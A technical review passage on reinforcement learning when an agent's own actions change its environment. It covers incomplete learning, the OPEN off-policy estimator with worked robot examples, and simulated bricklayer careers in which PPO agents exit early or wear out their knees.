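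Suppose y is a firm's sales, x is its advertising effort, and the effort costs x²/2. A firm that maximises its expected profit in the current period sets x equal to its estimate of β. Suppose α and β are both 10, but the firm believes they are 26 and 8. It sets x at 8 and expects sales of 26 + 8 × 8 = 90. Actual sales average 10 + 10 × 8, which is also 90. The firm makes an average profit of 58. Raising x to 10 would increase this to 60, but the firm believes it would reduce it to 56.

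Random fluctuations in sales are not enough to correct this mistake. They shift the firm's estimate of β, which changes its advertising slightly. But, as with the robot that ran every day, actions close to the past average reveal little about β, so the next change in the estimate tends to be smaller, and the next change in advertising smaller still. This variation shrinks so quickly that the total information about β stays finite, even over an infinite number of periods.

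The theorem covers any rule that is smooth near certainty and meets one further condition. Let h(a, b) be the action the agent would take if it were certain that α = a and β = b. The condition is

∂h/∂b ≠ h × ∂h/∂a

The condition requires the action to respond to changes in the estimated slope that the data at the current action could not detect. If this holds for almost all parameter values, the agent has no chance of learning the truth, and it could work this out before it started. Responding to beliefs in this way prevents learning because it shrinks the variation in actions.

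The firm in the example overrates its baseline sales, much as the manager overrated her ability. Overconfidence is an assumption in the 2018 model, but in this example it can develop from bad luck with the data. A firm with the same prior and rule but different luck can become underconfident.

A rule that aims to bring the predicted outcome to a fixed target violates the theorem's condition, and Kaji and colleagues say that complete learning can then be likely. The theorem also doesn't cover agents that experiment at random, because it assumes rules with no deliberate randomness. Kaji and colleagues leave agents that plan ahead, and so value information, to a companion paper. But they point out that short-sighted rules are natural for automated systems, including AI agents that take over a recurring decision.

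### Outcomes the learner thought impossible

The manager, the player and the firm can all find some explanation for whatever they see. In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) study an agent that sees an outcome that is impossible under every theory it holds. They represent a theory as a causal model, a set of equations that determine each variable from the others. The agent assigns probabilities to such models and has fallback beliefs to adopt if the evidence rules all of them out.

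The main example is the story of a colonial governor in India who offered a bounty for dead cobras. In his model, the snake population is 1 without a bounty and 0 with one, because people will hunt the snakes. He has not considered that people might breed them. When he introduces the bounty, the population rises to 2. His model cannot explain this, so he adopts one that includes breeding and withdraws the bounty.

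Members of an imaginary tribe believe that the sun rises only because they perform a ritual every morning. The sun rises after each ritual, as their model predicts. Only skipping the ritual could prove them wrong, and their belief gives them a strong reason not to skip it, so the mistake lasts. The governor, by contrast, discovered his error because the action he preferred happened to expose it.

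His recovery also depends on the generous assumption that his fallback is the correct model, so the example does not explain how he would think of breeding. And in these equations, the population returns to 1 as soon as the bounty is withdrawn, whereas snakes that had escaped from breeders would presumably remain.

Even with fallback beliefs, an agent may never settle. In another example, an agent chooses between left and right, each of which actually pays off half the time. The agent considers only two models. In one, right pays off 75% of the time and left 50%, and in the other the figures are reversed. When the agent keeps choosing right, it eventually sees too few successes for the first model and switches to left. It then sees too few successes for the second model and switches back. Neither model becomes impossible, so the agent keeps switching forever and never turns to its fallback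 beliefs.

Nothing forces the RoboToy robot that blames ageing to revise its beliefs either. As a partial remedy, Halpern and colleagues suggest an agent that allows for the possibility that its list of models may be incomplete. It gives each action some probability of producing a surprise and assigns a value to being surprised. But they note that this affects its choice only when the familiar options look poor. Such a robot might not try walking until running brought low rewards, and by then its motors would already be worn.

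## Predicting how a policy will perform when past actions changed the environment

Suppose a robot has spent months mostly running and now has to decide whether to walk. It needs to predict how well each gait would perform from now on, but most of its data comes from running. Off-policy evaluation estimates how one policy would perform using data gathered by another, but it normally assumes that the environment stays the same. Chandak and colleagues developed an estimator called OPEN (off-policy evaluation for non-stationary domains) that can handle passive, active and hybrid change.

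### A chain of decision processes

OPEN divides the agent's life into episodes, such as days. Episode i takes place in a POMDP called Mᵢ, and the next episode takes place in Mᵢ₊₁, which may have different rules. The probability of each possible successor is

T(m, h, m′) = Pr(Mᵢ₊₁ = m′ | Mᵢ = m, Hᵢ = h)

where Hᵢ is the record of what the agent observed, did and earned in episode i. If h makes no difference to this probability, the change is passive. In RoboToy it does make a difference, because a day of running leads to a process with more worn motors.

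The performance Jᵢ(π) is the average return that the evaluation policy π would earn in Mᵢ. The data consist of n recorded episodes and the probability of each action under the behaviour policy β, which chose it. The aim is to predict the total of Jᵢ(π) over the next L episodes if the agent switches to π.

If the environment could change in any way at all, the past would tell us nothing about the future. OPEN therefore assumes that the environment may change but the way it changes does not, a condition called higher-order stationarity. Formally, take any process m in which π has performance j, and let π′ be whatever policy the agent uses in episode i. Then

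Pr(Jᵢ₊₁(π) = j′ | Mᵢ = m; π′) = Pr(Jᵢ₊₁(π) = j′ | Jᵢ(π) = j; π′)

The left side is the chance that π's performance will be j′ in the next episode, given a full description of the environment, and the right side is the same chance given only π's current performance. The two are equal in every episode only if the rule by which the environment changes stays fixed and π's current performance contains everything about the environment that matters for predicting its next performance.

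RoboToy meets this requirement if each time it runs, later returns fall by 5%, because how well walking performs tomorrow then depends on how well it performs today and which gait the robot chooses today. We don't need to measure the motors, because walking's performance already reflects their condition. The doctoral thesis *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Problems* (Chandak, 2022) also describes a version that forecasts the hidden condition itself.

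### Estimating past performance

Suppose the robot has chosen its gait at random every day, running with probability 0.8 and walking with probability 0.2, and we want to evaluate a policy of always walking. On most days the robot ran, so we don't know what walking would have earned. Like Prognosticator, OPEN handles this with importance weighting, which multiplies each recorded return by the probability of the recorded action under π, divided by its probability under β. A walking day gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and a running day gets 0. While the motors are new, walking earns 8, so the estimate is 40 on a walking day and 0 on a running day. Averaged over the robot's random choices, the estimate is 0.2 × 40 = 8, the true value, although each day's estimate is far from it.

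When an episode has several steps, the weights multiply:

Ĵᵢ(π) = the sum over steps t of ρᵢᵗ × Rᵢᵗ

Rᵢᵗ is the reward at step t, and ρᵢᵗ is the product of the ratios π/β for the actions up to that step. The weight for the whole episode is ρᵢ.

### Correcting the recorded wear

We now have an estimate of walking's performance on every past day. The robot ran on 80% of those days, which wore down its motors by an average of 4% a day and lowered walking's expected return from 8 to 7.68 and then 7.37. This decline would stop if the robot started walking, so extending the trend would underestimate walking's future performance.

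OPEN therefore asks a second counterfactual question: what would π have earned in episode i + 1 if the agent had also used π in episode i? Chandak and colleagues prove that applying the weight of the earlier episode answers it:

E[Jᵢ₊₁(π) | Jᵢ(π) = j, using π] = E[ρᵢ × Ĵᵢ₊₁(π) | Mᵢ = m, using β]

For the robot with new motors, there are four possible pairs of days.

| Today | Tomorrow | Probability | Estimate for walking tomorrow | Same estimate with today's weight |
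|---|---|---|---|---|
| walk | walk | 0.04 | 40 | 200 |
| run | walk | 0.16 | 38 | 0 |
| walk | run | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| run | run | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | 7.68 | 8.00 |

The second weight removes the 4% loss from the average, because it counts only days that followed a walk. The method works because the motors respond to what the robot did, regardless of which policy chose the action. A day on which the robot happened to walk therefore shows what a walking policy would have done to the motors. Such days are too rare in the records, and the weight corrects for that.

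The correction can reverse a decision. Suppose that on the last recorded day the robot would have earned 5 by walking and 6.25 by running. If both rewards kept falling by 4% a day, it would earn about 120 over the next 200 days by walking and 150 by running, so it should run. With the correct rates, no loss for walking and 5% a day for running, it would earn 1,000 by walking and about 119 by running.

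We can estimate the damage from a run indirectly by using OPEN to evaluate a walking policy and a running policy on the same data. If the motors' aging also reduces performance by a fraction δ each day, walking's performance is multiplied by 1 − δ each day and running's by (1 − δ)(1 − α). Dividing the second factor by the first leaves 1 − α, which is the effect of a run. We can separate this effect from aging because this robot sometimes walked at random, unlike the robot that ran every day.

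### Removing the bias caused by noise

OPEN finds the daily rate of change by regressing tomorrow's weighted performance estimate on today's estimate. The simplest version fits a straight line through zero with slope θ, which should be 1 for walking. Both sides of the regression contain noise because neither day's performance is known exactly.

Noise in the quantity to be predicted averages out over many days, but noise in the input biases the slope of the fitted line. When today's estimate is high, it is usually partly because of luck, which will not carry over to tomorrow. The fit does not separate this luck from real performance, so the line comes out too flat. Suppose each day's return in the example also varies by chance with a standard deviation of 4. While the motors are nearly new, the slope is then 0.8, however many such days we collect. We would forecast that walking will earn 6.4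 tomorrow and 5.1 the day after, even though walking does no damage.

Chandak and colleagues calculate that the slope tends towards θ × S/(S + V), where S is the average squared performance and V is the variance of the noise in the estimates. Their calculation assumes that the noise in the input is uncorrelated with the noise in the target, but the two are usually correlated because today's weight appears in both. The slope is still biased, but the formula can greatly overstate the bias. In this example it gives 0.16 instead of 0.8.

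OPEN removes the bias with an instrumental variable, a tool that economists use for similar problems. An instrument is a third quantity that is related to the true input but not to the noise in it. OPEN can use yesterday's estimate. It is related to today's performance because the motors change gradually, and it is unrelated to today's luck. The regression then has two stages. The first predicts today's estimate from yesterday's, and the second uses that prediction, in place of the noisy estimate, to predict tomorrow's. For a straight line through zero, the two stages reduce to

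θ̂ = (sum of Ĵᵢ₋₁ × ρᵢ × Ĵᵢ₊₁) / (sum of Ĵᵢ₋₁ × Ĵᵢ)

In the example, using yesterday's estimate to predict today's gives a slope of 0.16, and using it to predict tomorrow's weighted estimate also gives 0.16. Noise has reduced both slopes by the same factor, so dividing one by the other gives the correct answer, 1.

Chandak and colleagues prove that this estimate converges to the true slope as the number of episodes grows, provided that the relations are linear, successive estimates are correlated, and the signal persists. In RoboToy, a robot that keeps running ends up earning almost nothing, so later days contain almost no information about the slope. More data of this kind would eventually stop improving the estimate.

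Even without bias, the estimates vary a lot. In the table above, the correct average of 8 comes from a value of 200 that occurs one time in 25. OPEN reduces this variation by leaving each return as recorded and instead weighting each pair of episodes in the regression in proportion to ρᵢ × ρᵢ₊₁. In the example, only pairs of walking days count, and they count equally, so the regression uses values near 8 instead of 200. The estimate still converges to the true slope under the same conditions.

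In the experiments, OPEN uses the unweighted return and a steadier, normalised version of the importance-weighted return as instruments, because the simple version's instrument, the previous episode's importance-weighted estimate, was too noisy. It also uses several hundred past episodes (300, according to Chandak), whereas the theorems cover only one.

In its last step, OPEN forecasts the policy's performance over the next L episodes. It predicts the first from the smoothed estimates of recent episodes, adds that prediction to the series, and uses the extended series to predict the next, repeating this for each remaining episode.

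### Experiments

Chandak and colleagues tested OPEN in five simulated environments.

| Environment | What changes | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| RoboToy | Running wears out the motors | active |
| RoboToy-Passive | Rewards for both gaits fluctuate | passive |
| Mountain car | The engine weakens after each episode in proportion to the car's average speed | active |
| Diabetes treatment | A simulated patient's insulin sensitivity and other traits swing between two settings | passive |
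| MEDEVAC | Urgent calls become more and less frequent, and each air ambulance gets slower the more it flies | hybrid |

Mountain car is a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The US Food and Drug Administration has approved the diabetes simulator, in which each episode covers one day of a patient's life. In MEDEVAC, a controller sends four air ambulances to emergencies of three priority levels in 34 zones of a conflict region. Sending an ambulance to a minor emergency may leave none for a serious one.

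In each environment, the researchers recorded 2,000 episodes under one policy and predicted how another, the evaluation policy, would perform over the next 200. To find its true performance, they copied the environment as it stood at the end of the recording and averaged the results of 30 simulated futures. They ran 30 trials at each of several speeds of change, starting with no change. In both versions of RoboToy, the recorded policy mostly walked and the evaluation policy ran more often, the reverse of the example above. In the other environments, the evaluation policy was nearly optimal for an unchanging version of the task. The recorded policy followed it half the time and otherwise acted at random.

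The experiments compared OPEN with three other methods. Weighted importance sampling (WIS) averages the reweighted past returns without accounting for change. A sliding-window version does the same with only the last 400 episodes. Prognosticator forecasts from the date alone.

The researchers measured prediction error by bias and mean squared error. Bias is the gap between the true value and the average prediction over the 30 trials. Mean squared error also includes how widely individual predictions scatter. The researchers graphed both measures but gave no table of values. Their written analysis ranks OPEN, Prognosticator and WIS as follows.

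| Environment | Bias | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| RoboToy (active) | OPEN best when there is change, but worst when there is none | OPEN best, then Prognosticator, then WIS |
| Mountain car (active) | OPEN best, even without change; Prognosticator better than WIS | OPEN good, Prognosticator poor |
| MEDEVAC (hybrid) | OPEN better than the others under change | OPEN good at speeds 0 and 1, relatively poor at speed 2 |
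| Diabetes and RoboToy-Passive (passive) | OPEN best when there is change, WIS best overall when there is none | Same as for bias |

On MEDEVAC at speed 2, OPEN had the lowest bias, so its predictions were about right on average, but individual predictions were often far off. This matters to anyone who wants to use the method, because a real ambulance service has one history and gets only one prediction.

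Chandak doubts that OPEN's success in the unchanging version of mountain car means much, because WIS happens to have a high bias there. WIS is generally more reliable when the environment doesn't change.

OPEN also did better than Prognosticator under passive change, which is more surprising because Prognosticator was built for exactly this case and the second weighting has nothing to correct. Chandak and colleagues attribute this to Prognosticator's curves, which are sums of waves. With few waves the curves miss the trend, and with many they fit the noise and extrapolate poorly. Shimizu and colleagues similarly argue that the date alone is too little information to learn a future trend from.

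This makes the results under active change harder to interpret. OPEN differs from Prognosticator both in correcting for the agent's own effect and in forecasting from past performance instead of the date. Since OPEN also outperforms Prognosticator where there is no such effect, part of its advantage must come from better forecasting. Measuring how much the correction contributes would require running OPEN without the second weight, but the published sensitivity tests vary only the number of past episodes OPEN uses and the number of waves in Prognosticator's curves.

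### When past returns do not reveal the wear

OPEN assumes that past performance reflects the state of the machine. Chandak and colleagues describe an industrial motor that deteriorates without any effect on performance until the day it breaks. Because the performance estimates stay level until then, OPEN would forecast no change and miss the breakdown.

Looking further back solves some problems of this kind. In another of their examples, a hidden variable rises by 1 every episode and performance is its sine, so it moves up and down in a regular wave. A performance of 0.5 could be on its way up or on its way down. The two latest values settle the question, because

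sin(i + 1) = 2 cos(1) × sin(i) − sin(i − 1)

This relation is linear, so OPEN's regression can learn it. But a longer history doesn't always help. Suppose walking earned 7.6 today instead of 8. If the motors are worn, it will earn 7.6 again tomorrow, but if the day was unusually cold, the return will go back to 8. OPEN can use past returns to tell these cases apart only if cold spells follow some pattern.

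Delayed damage violates an assumption behind OPEN, which corrects each transition with the weight of one episode. This assumes that the environment responds to what the agent did in that episode and not separately to what it did before. Chandak and colleagues note that if several past episodes affect a transition, each needs its own weight. Suppose the damage from a run depended on everything the robot had done in the past week. To evaluate walking, we would need data from seven walking days in a row. If the robot walks one day in five, the probability that any given seven days are all walking days is 1 in 78,125.

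The rule governing how the environment changes may itself change. For example, a gear can wear slowly until its hardened surface is gone, then wear quickly. This matters most when the evaluation policy wears the machine faster than the recorded policy did, because it will soon reach levels of wear that are missing from the data. OPEN does seem to work despite some departures from the assumption. The diabetes simulator is a system of non-linear equations in which performance need not follow any simple trend, but OPEN still gave the best predictions when the patient's traits were changing.

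### When the data lack the right actions

Importance weighting also requires that the behaviour policy had a reasonable chance of taking every action the evaluation policy would take. A robot that runs on 80% of days and walks on the rest produces about 80 pairs of consecutive walking days in 2,000 days, while one that runs on 99% of days will probably produce none. The tracking learner in RoboToy ran every day, so the weight for walking would be 1 divided by 0, and OPEN could not predict how well walking would perform, however much of the learner's data it had.

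In mountain car, diabetes and MEDEVAC, the researchers guaranteed this variety by mixing the evaluation policy into the recorded one. The ratio of an action's probability under the evaluation policy to its probability under the recorded policy therefore never exceeds 2. But the ratios multiply over an episode, and mountain car episodes last up to 30 steps, so an episode's weight could in principle reach 2³⁰, or about a billion. A few episodes with very large weights can then dominate the estimate.

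As a possible remedy, Chandak suggests that future work combine these products with marginalised weights. *Marginalized Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* compares how often each policy would be in a given situation and take a given action at step t, without multiplying the ratios for all the earlier steps. This requires knowing the agent's situation, which is partly hidden in these problems.

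OPEN also requires the probability that each recorded action would be chosen. A robot can log this, but the decades of medical records that motivate the paper are unlikely to include it for doctors' treatment choices. One could estimate these probabilities, but this might add bias. If doctors gave stronger drugs to patients who looked sicker, and the records don't mention how the patients looked, the weights would be wrong and the drugs might seem to cause harm that was due to the illness.

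Finally, OPEN gives a single figure with no margin of error. Chandak and colleagues write that "using it as-is in safety critical settings would be irresponsible". The alternative is a method that gives margins of error but assumes that nothing changes, and Chandak's thesis shows that such a method can be wrong far more often than intended. In a simulated recommender system, he tested two methods that replace a trusted policy only when they are confident that the new one is better. Both were designed to be wrong at most 5% of the time. The method that ignored change deployed worse policies 19.8% of the time when change was slow and 11.9% when it was fast. Its error rate was lower under fast change because its estimates were so uncertain that it kept the trusted policy more often. The other method, SPIN, allowed for smooth change and deployed worse policies between 4.7% and 6.6% of the time.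 But SPIN assumes that the agent's actions do not cause the change, so it would not be safe for RoboToy.

### Work since OPEN

Before OPEN, methods such as *Predictive Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Nonstationary Decision Problems* (2017) forecast a policy's return in future episodes, but only for passive change. Several later papers also focus on making better use of old data and do not consider how the agent changed the environment. For example, *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments* (2023) borrows a technique from survey statistics to combine older data with predicted rewards without large bias.

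Shimizu and colleagues look for past periods that resemble the future one. To predict how a policy will perform next December, their estimator selects the records from past Decembers, reweights them for the difference between policies, and uses a regression to adjust for whatever else has changed since. This requires that the relevant feature of the future period has occurred before. If a motor is more worn than ever before, the records contain no matching period.

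More recent work on adaptation often does not distinguish changes the agent caused from other changes. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) surveys agents that adapt by using their recent experience as input, without retraining. It classifies changing environments by what changes, how the change unfolds over time, and what evidence of it the agent can observe. A robot that wears out its motors and a robot that rusts could fall into the same class, although slowing down would help only the first. *NS-Gym*, a set of simulated changing environments, became the basis of a 2026 competition for agents that adapt to change.

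*Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) considers changes to a component that have no effect on what happens under the current policy, so even perfect records of normal operation could not reveal them. Its method uses targeted interventions to expose the change before the machine gets its next task. For a motor whose wear doesn't show in normal operation, this could mean a short test under heavy load, which would itself cause a little wear.

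## A simulated career that wears out the worker

The industrial motor that Chandak and colleagues describe shows no sign of wear until it breaks. Maass and Janzen (2026), in *Completion vs Optimality*, study a related problem, in which damage builds up for decades and the agent finds the limit only by reaching it. They simulated a bricklayer with a 49-year career and a basketball player with a 20-season career, and trained reinforcement learning agents to manage both careers.

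### Cumulative-damage problems

In a cumulative-damage problem, as Maass and Janzen define it, damage starts at zero and never decreases. The best-paid activity does the most damage. The agent cannot see the damage, only a signal that rises with it. The career ends when the damage crosses a limit that the agent is not told in advance. Standard methods for safe reinforcement learning assume instead that the agent sees a running cost at every step.

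An agent can fail by ending its career early, called a failure of completion, or by reaching the last year with a lower return than the best plan would have given, called a failure of optimality. A single score can hide the difference. For example, a bricklayer who leaves the trade at 27 has better knees than one who works until 65, so comparing only their knees would favour the failed career.

### The simulated bricklayer and basketball player

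The bricklayer starts work at 16. Every year the agent divides its time among seven activities and sets an effort level between 0 and 1 for each.

| Activity | Output score | Hazard to the knee |
|---|---|---|
| Laying blocks | 105 | 90 |
| Scaffold work | 85 | 55 |
| Cutting and grinding | 65 | 35 |
| Pointing and finishing | 62 | 25 |
| Mixing mortar | 60 | 50 |
| Coordination | 45 | 5 |
| Light repair | 32 | 10 |

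Strain on the knee is proportional to effort, but output is proportional to effort to the power 0.6. Working at a fifth of full effort therefore produces 38% of the output with 20% of the strain.

The simulator tracks two parts of the knee. Cartilage damage, D, runs from 0 to 1 and reduces output once it passes 0.30. The condition of the meniscus, a pad that cushions the joint, starts at 1 and can only fall. Its decline accelerates below 0.6, and a worn meniscus also speeds up cartilage damage.

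The cartilage does not quite fit the definition, because it recovers slightly every year. Under the published formulas, a slim 30-year-old with a healthy meniscus who laid blocks at half effort all year would add 0.013 of cartilage damage and recover 0.015.

The career ends early if the bricklayer spends an average of less than 15% of their time laying blocks over five years, because such a worker is considered to no longer fill the role. A severe loss of capacity can also end it. The basketball simulator follows a power forward from age 18 to 38. Post play, the physical contest near the basket, pays best and does the most damage. The team releases a player who spends less than 12% of his time on it over three seasons.

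For comparison, Maass and Janzen computed a plan by dynamic programming. This method works backwards from the last year, finding the best effort for each combination of age, cartilage damage and meniscus condition on a grid. Unlike the learning agents, the planner has access to the simulator's rules and the hidden damage.

### Careers that end early

The learning agents used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy-gradient method. Policy-gradient methods try actions, estimate which ones led to higher returns, and make those more probable. PPO limits how much the policy can change in one update.

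| Training | Bricklayer's mean age at exit | Basketball player's mean age at exit |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.8 | 22.6 |
| Practice past the limit | 24.7 | 21.2 |
| Practice past the limit, with a fixed mix of activities | 65 | 38 |

Maass and Janzen gave the agent experience of later years by letting it practise in a copy of the simulator where careers continued past the limit. In this copy, the bricklayer lost one point of reward for each year it spent less than 15% of its time laying blocks. The real limit returned for testing. This practice made careers shorter. Half of the 20 training runs produced a bricklayer that lost its job at 21, the earliest age at which the five-year rule can apply. The earliest possible age in basketball is also 21, so most of the basketball players must have lost their place almost immediately.

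After standard training, the bricklayer lost the job in all 2,000 test careers by laying too few blocks. Worn-out knees were not the cause. Cartilage damage averaged only 0.16 when the job ended, about half the level at which it starts to reduce output.

This is hard to reconcile with the paper's explanation that a greedy policy runs into the limit. Laying blocks is the best-paid activity, so a fully greedy agent would do nothing else and would never break the rule. Maass and Janzen also point out that the agent's observations omit its record of the past five years and so do not show how close it is to losing the job. That makes the rule harder to learn, but it does not explain why the agent would give up its best-paid work.

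They blame the penalty for the even shorter careers after extended practice, arguing that it pushes the time spent laying blocks towards zero. But a penalty for laying too few blocks should increase that time. The penalty may still have made the mistake harder to correct, because it is the same size whether the agent spends 14% of its time laying blocks or none. A small increase therefore doesn't reduce the penalty for an agent far below the threshold.

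The training objective is another possible cause. The method subtracts a running average of past rewards, which Maass and Janzen describe as a way to reduce noise. If the code subtracts this average from each year's reward, a year of average work counts as zero and losing the job carries no penalty. *Nociception as a Control Primitive* (Maass, 2026), a follow-up study of other simulated workers and machines, reports this problem in its own experiments. Training there maximised average reward per step, so a shorter career carried no penalty. Maass does not say whether the same fault affected the bricklayer.

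When the agent had to use the planner's mix of activities and learned only how hard to work, all ten runs reached 65. This also worked when the real limit applied during training, so the agent did not need to practise past it. But the planner's mix always includes enough block laying, so the agent could no longer break the rule that had ended the earlier careers and did not have to learn to follow it.

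### Why the warning signal did not help

The bricklaying agent observes the signal S = 1 + 2.5 × D^1.8, where D is the damage level. Maass and Janzen fitted this formula to measurements of pain sensitivity in people with knee arthritis. The signal is 1 with no damage, only 1.09 at the damage level where the standard careers ended, and 2.49 at a damage level of 0.75. Agents that received the signal left the trade 0.65 years earlier than agents that received a zero in its place, a difference well within the variation between runs. The paper attributes this to the signal becoming informative only when damage exceeds 0.3, a level these agents never reached.

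That is true of the signal's range, but a more sensitive signal would probably not have saved these careers, because the knee did not end them. The agent needed a warning that it was laying too few blocks.

When wear limits performance, better information about the body can help. Estimates of joint strength, for example, helped the damaged robots that Zhang and colleagues simulated. In an earlier bricklayer simulation, described in *Evolving Afferent Architectures*, Maass, Janzen and colleagues (2026) instead used an evolutionary algorithm to design artificial sensors that respond to stress on the knee as it occurs, before much damage has built up. Policies trained for 80-year-olds had an average work intensity of 0.53, compared with 0.64 for 20-year-olds. However, the reward also fell with every bit of new damage, so the agent did not have to link early effort to distant consequences.

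Maass's follow-up comes closer to a fair test of feeling the wear. It simulates 2,000 floor layers who feel the strain of an activity only while doing it. A career ends when the worker's total output falls below half the healthy level, which worn knees can cause.

| Floor layer | Mean age at end of career | Career output |
|---|---|---|
| Works at full effort and feels nothing | 55.2 | 33.7 |
| Feels the present strain but does not remember it | 56.2 | 34.3 |
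| Feels the strain and remembers it | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| Chooses gentle work from the first day | 61.5 | 34.4 |

The floor layers without memory switched away from heavy work when it hurt and returned to it when the pain stopped, 6.6 times in an average career, while those with memory never returned. The floor layers who knew from the start which work was gentle lasted longest but produced less.

Maass also proves that workers cannot learn how fast their own knees wear without wearing them, because tough and fragile knees differ only in proportion to the damage already done. The RoboToy robot that had always walked faced the same problem. Knowledge from other people's careers lets a worker avoid this damage, so the comparison between feeling strain and following a known schedule depends heavily on what the worker knows at the start.

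### Full effort from the first year

Eight of the ten bricklaying agents with a fixed mix worked at full effort at age 16, then slowed steadily to about a fifth of full effort by 60. Their meniscus condition at 65 was 0.52. The other two started at lower effort and finished at 0.64 and 0.83. The planner kept effort low throughout and finished at 0.79, which was 0.27 higher than the eight agents' 0.52.

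Within the first 10,000 of about a million training steps, all eight had settled on starting at full effort. It made almost no difference whether the practice careers lasted 13, 20, 30 or 49 years. At each length, between six and eight of every ten agents ended up with the same pattern and the same final condition.

Maass and Janzen say this happens because there is no damage at the start. Extra effort is rewarded immediately, while the loss it causes is spread over many later years, so the first update tends to make full effort more likely. The agent then starts more of its practice careers at full effort, and these make up a growing share of the data for later updates.

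They formalise the first step in a minimal example. Each year the agent chooses a low effort a or a high effort b. Damage rises by κ times the effort, and the reward is effortᵝ × (1 − D)². The agent initially picks each effort half the time. The expected first update for an undamaged worker is then proportional to q(0, b) − q(0, a), the difference between the expected returns of starting with high and with low effort. Proposition 1 states that this update favours high effort if

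bᵝ − aᵝ > 2(H − 1) × κ × m × (b − a)

where H is the length of the career in years and m is the average of aᵝ and bᵝ. The left side is the immediate gain from working hard in the first year, and the right side is an upper limit on what the extra damage can cost afterwards.

For the bricklayer, the paper uses a = 0.05, b = 1, β = 0.6 and κ = 0.075. Working hard in the first year gains 0.83 immediately but adds 0.071 to the damage, which can cause a loss of at most about 0.083 in each later year. The gain is therefore sure to exceed the total loss only if the career lasts no more than about 11 years.

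The bricklayer's career lasts 49 years. Maass and Janzen answer that their condition is sufficient but not necessary, so high effort could still be favoured beyond 11 years. If we add up the later losses exactly in the minimal example, instead of using the upper limit, high effort remains favoured for careers of up to 15 years. Over 49 years the losses come to about 1.0, more than the immediate gain, so the expected first update would favour low effort. The proposition alone therefore does not explain why agents that practised 49-year careers chose full effort.

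The simulator differs from the minimal example in ways that make early effort more attractive. Damage doesn't reduce the simulated bricklayer's reward until it reaches 0.30, whereas in the minimal example it lowers the reward from the beginning. The simulator's formulas also give a damage rate of about 0.027 a year for full-time block laying at full effort, because they include a factor of 0.355 that is missing from the calculation for the proposition. At that rate the guarantee would extend to about 29 years, but 49 years would still be too long.

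The training records do not show that the first update was decisive, either. Ten thousand steps amount to about 200 careers of 49 years, so the agents that practised full careers had experienced old age many times by then. Maass and Janzen repeated the experiment with agents that initially worked at about a fifth of full effort. They had decided beforehand that six or more escapes from the usual pattern would confirm their account and three or fewer would refute it. By their criteria, four of the ten agents escaped, which fell between the two thresholds. But after training, two of those four still began their careers at full effort and differed from the usual pattern only later in the career. In total, eight of the ten began at full effort, the same number as before, which suggests a persistent pull towards full effort rather than an unlucky start to training.

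### How policy-gradient methods get stuck

Policy-gradient methods can settle on a bad action even when nothing wears out. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) study an agent that chooses between two levers, where one gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. Before each update, the method subtracts a fixed number from the reward. If that number is −1, the results are 2 and 1. Both are positive, so whichever lever the agent pulls becomes more probable. In simulations with a variant called natural policy gradient, the agent settled on the worse lever in 5% to 22% of runs, depending on the size of the updates. They also prove that the ordinary method converges to the better lever in this example.

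*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) measures this tendency by how quickly the probability of every other action would shrink if the agent sampled the same action forever. The faster it shrinks, the less chance the agent has to discover a mistake. Chung and colleagues show that keeping the probability of every action large enough at each step prevents the lock-in, though in a career simulation the agent would then keep trying damaging work.

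*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) presents another method, for policies that almost always choose an inferior action, which ordinary updates can take exponentially long to correct. The method weights each update by how much better the action did than expected and how improbable it was, so a rare success counts for more. Mei and Osband prove that this speeds up escape in simple choice problems. It could help the bricklaying agent abandon full effort only if the agent already estimated that low effort gives a better return over the whole career. Algorithms that credit actions for much later rewards address that estimation problem, but Maass and Janzen tested none of them.

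### Joint condition and total reward

The 0.27 gap measures the meniscus, while training maximises reward. A bricklayer who made almost no effort would have excellent knees and earn very little, so Maass and Janzen cannot be right in general that, among agents that complete their careers, a healthier meniscus always means a higher return. In the experiment with low initial effort, one agent finished at 0.85, better than the planner, by working below the planner's minimum effort of 0.20. The gap shows that starting at full effort left the knee in worse condition than the planner's schedule did, but not how much it reduced the reward.

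The planner could not choose efforts above 0.80 either, so it never evaluated the full-effort start that most agents chose. This probably made little difference, because a separate search that allowed efforts up to 1 reached almost exactly the same reward and joint condition.

The basketball results are less clear. Only four of the ten agents with a fixed mix settled into early full effort. They finished with a joint condition of 0.61, compared with the planner's 0.76, and the paper reports this gap of 0.15. Three others finished at about 0.71 and three at about 0.85, above the planner. Across all ten agents, the average gap is about 0.05.

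For basketball, Proposition 1 guarantees a push towards full effort in careers of up to 6 or 14 seasons, depending on the kind of joint damage considered. Agents that practised 15-season careers finished in slightly different condition from the rest, and Maass and Janzen read this as confirming the limit. But agents that practised 20-season careers, which are even further past the limit, matched those that practised 7- and 10-season careers.

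The two simulators share the same code and most of the same formulas for wear, so the basketball experiment tests different settings more than an independent model. Every learning agent used PPO. Maass and Janzen leave open whether a method that keeps behaviour more varied, or a penalty that increases gradually as the agent nears the limit, would prevent the early exits.

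## Tracing a late failure to an early action, in games and in software agents

Maass and Janzen's bricklaying agents used a general-purpose algorithm, though they had to connect full effort at age 16 with worn knees at 65. Other algorithms are designed for outcomes that arrive long after the actions that caused them. Researchers first tested these algorithms on games and small artificial problems, then adapted the ideas to software agents built on language models.

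One robot's week shows how they work. On Monday the robot runs or walks, with equal probability, and from Tuesday to Friday it always walks. With an undamaged motor, a day of running earns 10 and a day of walking earns 8. Running on Monday strains the motor, so walking earns only 6 on each of the next four days. On Saturday a coin toss decides whether the robot gets a bonus of 10, and on Sunday a mechanic repairs the motor. Before the bonus, a week that starts with a run earns 34 and a week that starts with a walk earns 40, because running gains 2 on Monday but loses 8 over the next four days.

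### Return redistribution

Suppose the robot receives the whole week's pay on Saturday night. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, proposed rewarding each step at once for how much it changes the forecast of the final total:

reward for step t = q(sₜ, aₜ) − q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

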